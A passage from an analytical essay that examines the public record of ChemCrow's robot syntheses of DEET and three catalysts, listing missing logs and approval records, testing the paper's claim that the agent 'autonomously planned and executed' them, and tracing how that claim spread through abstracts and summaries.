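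The difference matters slightly for how much credit GPT-4 deserves. "Plan" and "execute" closely match the tool names ReactionPlanner and ReactionExecute, so the longer request makes it easier to choose the right tools. With "synthesize", GPT-4 has to work out that it should call the robot. The requests in both published robot logs use "execute". The DEET user asked ChemCrow to "plan and execute", and the Takemoto request begins with "Execute". It is therefore uncertain whether the agent would have started the robot after a vaguer request.

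### What is public

| Record | What it contains about the robot runs |
|---|---|
| Journal article | Two example requests, descriptions of the tools and a statement that all four syntheses succeeded |
| Supplement | Four procedures with one measured mass each, and the results of 14 evaluation tasks |
| Reporting summary | A journal form about the design of the research |
| Source data | Unprocessed data from the evaluation of written answers |
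| ChemCrow-runs | Logs of the DEET and Takemoto robot sessions |
| ChemCrow-public | The main agent and 12 of its tools |
| NeurIPS workshop entry | The abstract, without reviews |

Bran and colleagues state that "all the experiments carried out in this study" are in ChemCrow-runs. This is only partly true of the robot sessions, because the collection has no robot log for Schreiner's or Ricci's catalyst. The preprint summarises the Schreiner session in a figure. The published material on Ricci's catalyst includes a plan from the evaluation, the reported procedure and a mass. It does not include a request or list of tool calls from the robot session, so readers can only assume that the session went like the others.

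The public code is missing some of the parts most useful here. Bran and colleagues describe it as the main agent with "a subset of 12 tools" but don't name them. ReactionExecute is probably not among them, because it is useless without the robot, which few people could access. The citation for the code's 2024 release lists the paper's four non-IBM authors but neither of its two IBM authors, which is weak evidence that the tool was left out.

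An outsider with the code of ReactionExecute could check whether the request for permission to launch a synthesis is a fixed part of the program, and what happens if the user refuses. The code would also contain the instructions for the language model that repaired the procedures, and any limit on the number of attempts. The code alone would not be enough to repeat the runs, which also depended on IBM's robot, its stock of chemicals and the 2023 version of GPT-4. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that closed models give researchers limited control and make individual results hard to reproduce.

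The article's photographs of RoboRXN don't help reconstruct the sessions. They come from IBM Research, which had released them under a Creative Commons licence. They show the platform but may not show any of these four reactions.

The four expert chemists' 56 sets of grades cover plans for three of the robot's four products, but they are weak evidence about the action sequences that reached the robot. To stop the graders from recognising ChemCrow's style, Bran and colleagues added a step that summarised its output, and they converted chemical names and SMILES strings into drawings. This was sensible for a blind comparison, but it meant that the chemists graded a summary of an English plan, which had itself been rewritten from an action sequence.

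Peer reviewers may have asked who started the robot, but neither publication seems to have reviews attached. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper by Bran and colleagues in its 2023 workshop *AI for Science: from Theory to Practice*, but provides only the abstract. The journal article lists a supplement, a reporting summary and source data as attachments, but no peer-review file, which some journals in the Nature group publish. The reporting summary probably doesn't identify who started the robot, because the standard form mostly covers statistics, software, data and study participants.

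### What is missing

The table lists six gaps in the record. The last column gives the document most likely to fill each one, assuming it was written and kept.

| Missing information | What is known | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved each launch | Someone typed "yes" in the DEET and Takemoto sessions | A signed laboratory notebook, or account records that identify the user |
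| What text that person saw | The output of those two sessions, which omits the final action sequence | The code of ReactionExecute and the saved output of the other two sessions |
| Validation messages | Two typical faults and some of the corrections | The platform's original replies |
| Number of repair cycles | No figure for any synthesis | The platform's record of every change to the action sequence |
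| Failed or refused runs | Four successes and no number of attempts | A list of every synthesis created for the project, including those that never started |
| Changes made by operators | None reported | The robot's run file, compared with the sequence that ChemCrow submitted |

IBM would have held most of these records, and the authors may not have been free to publish them. The DEET case should be the easiest to settle, because the log includes identifiers that IBM could use to look up the procedure.

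The missing information about operators matters most for the claim of autonomy. If someone at IBM changed a temperature or added a washing step before the robot started, a person wrote part of the procedure. This is a particular concern for DEET because the logged session and the reported procedure differ in stirring time and extraction. ChemCrow could have generated a different plan in another session, or a person could have edited the plan or done the extraction by hand. The robot's run file would show which of these happened.

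If the reported DEET sample came from another session, there were at least five launches for four reported syntheses. The extra run could have been a rehearsal or a demonstration rather than a failure, but it would still mean that the paper includes only some of the runs.

The number of attempts also affects how reliable ChemCrow appears. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in three works and the team repeats each synthesis until it succeeds. The four products would take about twelve attempts on average, but the published procedures and masses would look the same as if every attempt had worked. The reasons for any failures would matter too, because a plan that never passes the platform's checks is a software problem, while a valid plan that makes no product suggests that the predicted chemistry was wrong. A refusal by the user might be the most informative, because it would be direct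 evidence that somebody had looked at a plan and objected.

The approver's identity matters more for safety than for autonomy. A "yes" has the same effect on the program whether it comes from a professor or a student, but safety depends on whether that person could have recognised a bad procedure. In June 2023, Bran and colleagues wrote that the worldwide safety standard is to give only trained chemists access to chemical laboratories. In the article, they instead described those allowed access as people "who have received proper training", which could also include a trained technician or engineer. Neither version applies the standard to the user who approves a launch from a computer.

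Chemists don't normally report who switched on a stirrer or how many earlier attempts failed, and that is reasonable in an ordinary synthesis paper. Such a paper claims that a procedure makes a compound, and another chemist can test this by following the procedure. ChemCrow's compounds were already known, and the paper's main claim about them is that an agent planned and made them autonomously. Evaluating that claim requires a record of what humans contributed, because a description of the chemistry alone can't show how autonomous the agent was.

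### Was the execution autonomous?

In every version that reports the robot runs, the abstract states that the agent "autonomously planned and executed" the syntheses. The table divides this claim into stages. "Documented" means a log or figure shows the stage for a particular synthesis, and "inferred" means a general description or indirect evidence supports it.

| Stage | Who or what carried it out | Status |
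|---|---|---|
| Starting ChemCrow and typing the request | A person | Documented for DEET, Schreiner's and Takemoto's; inferred for Ricci's |
| Choosing the molecule | ChemCrow for DEET and Schreiner's; the user for Takemoto's | Documented for these three; unknown for Ricci's |
| Checking the target for weapons and explosives | ChemCrow's safety tools | Explosives check documented for DEET; the rest inferred |
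| Predicting the route and procedure | IBM's models | Documented for DEET and Takemoto's; inferred for the others |
| Repairing the action sequence | A language model for DEET; a language model and the user for Takemoto's | Documented for these two; unknown whether a user helped with the others |
| Permitting the launch | A person | Documented for DEET and Takemoto's; inferred for the others |
| Preparing solutions and the ampoule | Probably a person | Inferred |
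| Running the reaction | RoboRXN | Documented for DEET; inferred for the others |
| Diluting, filtering and injecting the sample | A robot or a person | Unknown |

According to Bran and colleagues, the DEET sample was diluted a hundredfold with the solvent acetonitrile and the catalyst samples tenfold, and all four were filtered before measurement. The supplement doesn't say whether RoboRXN did these steps. Robots can dilute and filter samples, and IBM's 2020 demonstration reportedly included automatic analysis.

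The record best covers the stages inside the computer, where ChemCrow did most of the work. In the DEET session, the user contributed nothing to the chemistry after typing the request. ChemCrow found a molecule, obtained a route and changed the procedure to suit the robot. A chemist would otherwise have had to do these tasks or at least supervise them.

Bran and colleagues seem to call a run autonomous when nobody directs the agent's intermediate steps, even if a person gives a single confirmation at the end. They describe the robot syntheses under the heading "Autonomous chemical synthesis" and the new light-absorbing molecule under "Human–AI collaboration". In the second case, a person instructed ChemCrow to train a model on existing data and suggest a molecule with a particular property. Bran and colleagues write that ChemCrow "guided" this discovery and don't claim that it executed the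 synthesis.

In this narrower sense, the claim holds for the DEET session. It holds less well for Takemoto's catalyst, because the user had to explain how the robot's ingredients were named before the repairs could continue. It is plausible but unconfirmed for Schreiner's and Ricci's catalysts, because both syntheses used one of the solutions that caused the naming problem.

It is harder to defend the claim that ChemCrow executed a synthesis than the claim that it planned one, even for DEET. ChemCrow planned the run and requested its start, but the robot could not start until a person agreed, and people had probably prepared the chemicals beforehand. Once the reaction was under way, the robot followed a fixed list of actions and ChemCrow had little to do with it. According to Bran and colleagues, ReactionExecute returns a success message when it has launched the action sequence, before anyone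 can know whether the chemistry worked. The published sessions contain no case in which ChemCrow received a measurement from the robot and changed the synthesis in response.

Researchers could measure how much the users contributed by giving ChemCrow the same requests under three conditions: no help beyond launch permission, help from someone untrained in chemistry, and help from an expert. They could then count the valid plans and successful syntheses. The developers of AutoLabs, a 2025 system for automated chemistry, compared these three levels of human involvement. The Takemoto synthesis would be a good test case for ChemCrow. A non-expert who knew the robot's inventory might have supplied the naming rule, but only someone who thought about concentrations would have noticed that the rule left the numbers unchanged.

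### How the claim spread

Readers could easily learn about the autonomous syntheses without learning about the permission step. In the journal article, Bran and colleagues mention permission to launch in two places in the methods section, the description of the Human tool and the last sentence about ReactionExecute. The abstract, results and conclusion don't mention it, although the results section has a paragraph on how ChemCrow repairs procedures without human help.

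The abstract then circulated by itself. The NeurIPS workshop entry, for example, repeats the statement that the agent "autonomously planned and executed" the syntheses, and a visitor who reads only that entry can't know that a user had to agree. The wording is the paper's own, and a short abstract can't include every condition.

The entry for the article by Bran and colleagues in the publication database of EPFL, the Swiss university that three of them listed as an affiliation, includes a summary that goes further. It states that ChemCrow has access to a robotic platform and "can autonomously solve tasks for designing or synthesizing chemicals such as drugs or materials". The journal's editors may have written the summary, since it refers to Bran and colleagues in the third person.

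The paper reports four completed syntheses, whereas the summary's "can" describes a general ability. The summary's examples also differ from the paper's. ChemCrow planned syntheses of several drugs for the evaluation, including atorvastatin and paracetamol, but Bran and colleagues don't report that the robot made any of them. Someone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that ChemCrow had made drugs in a laboratory without human involvement, which is more than the authors claimed.
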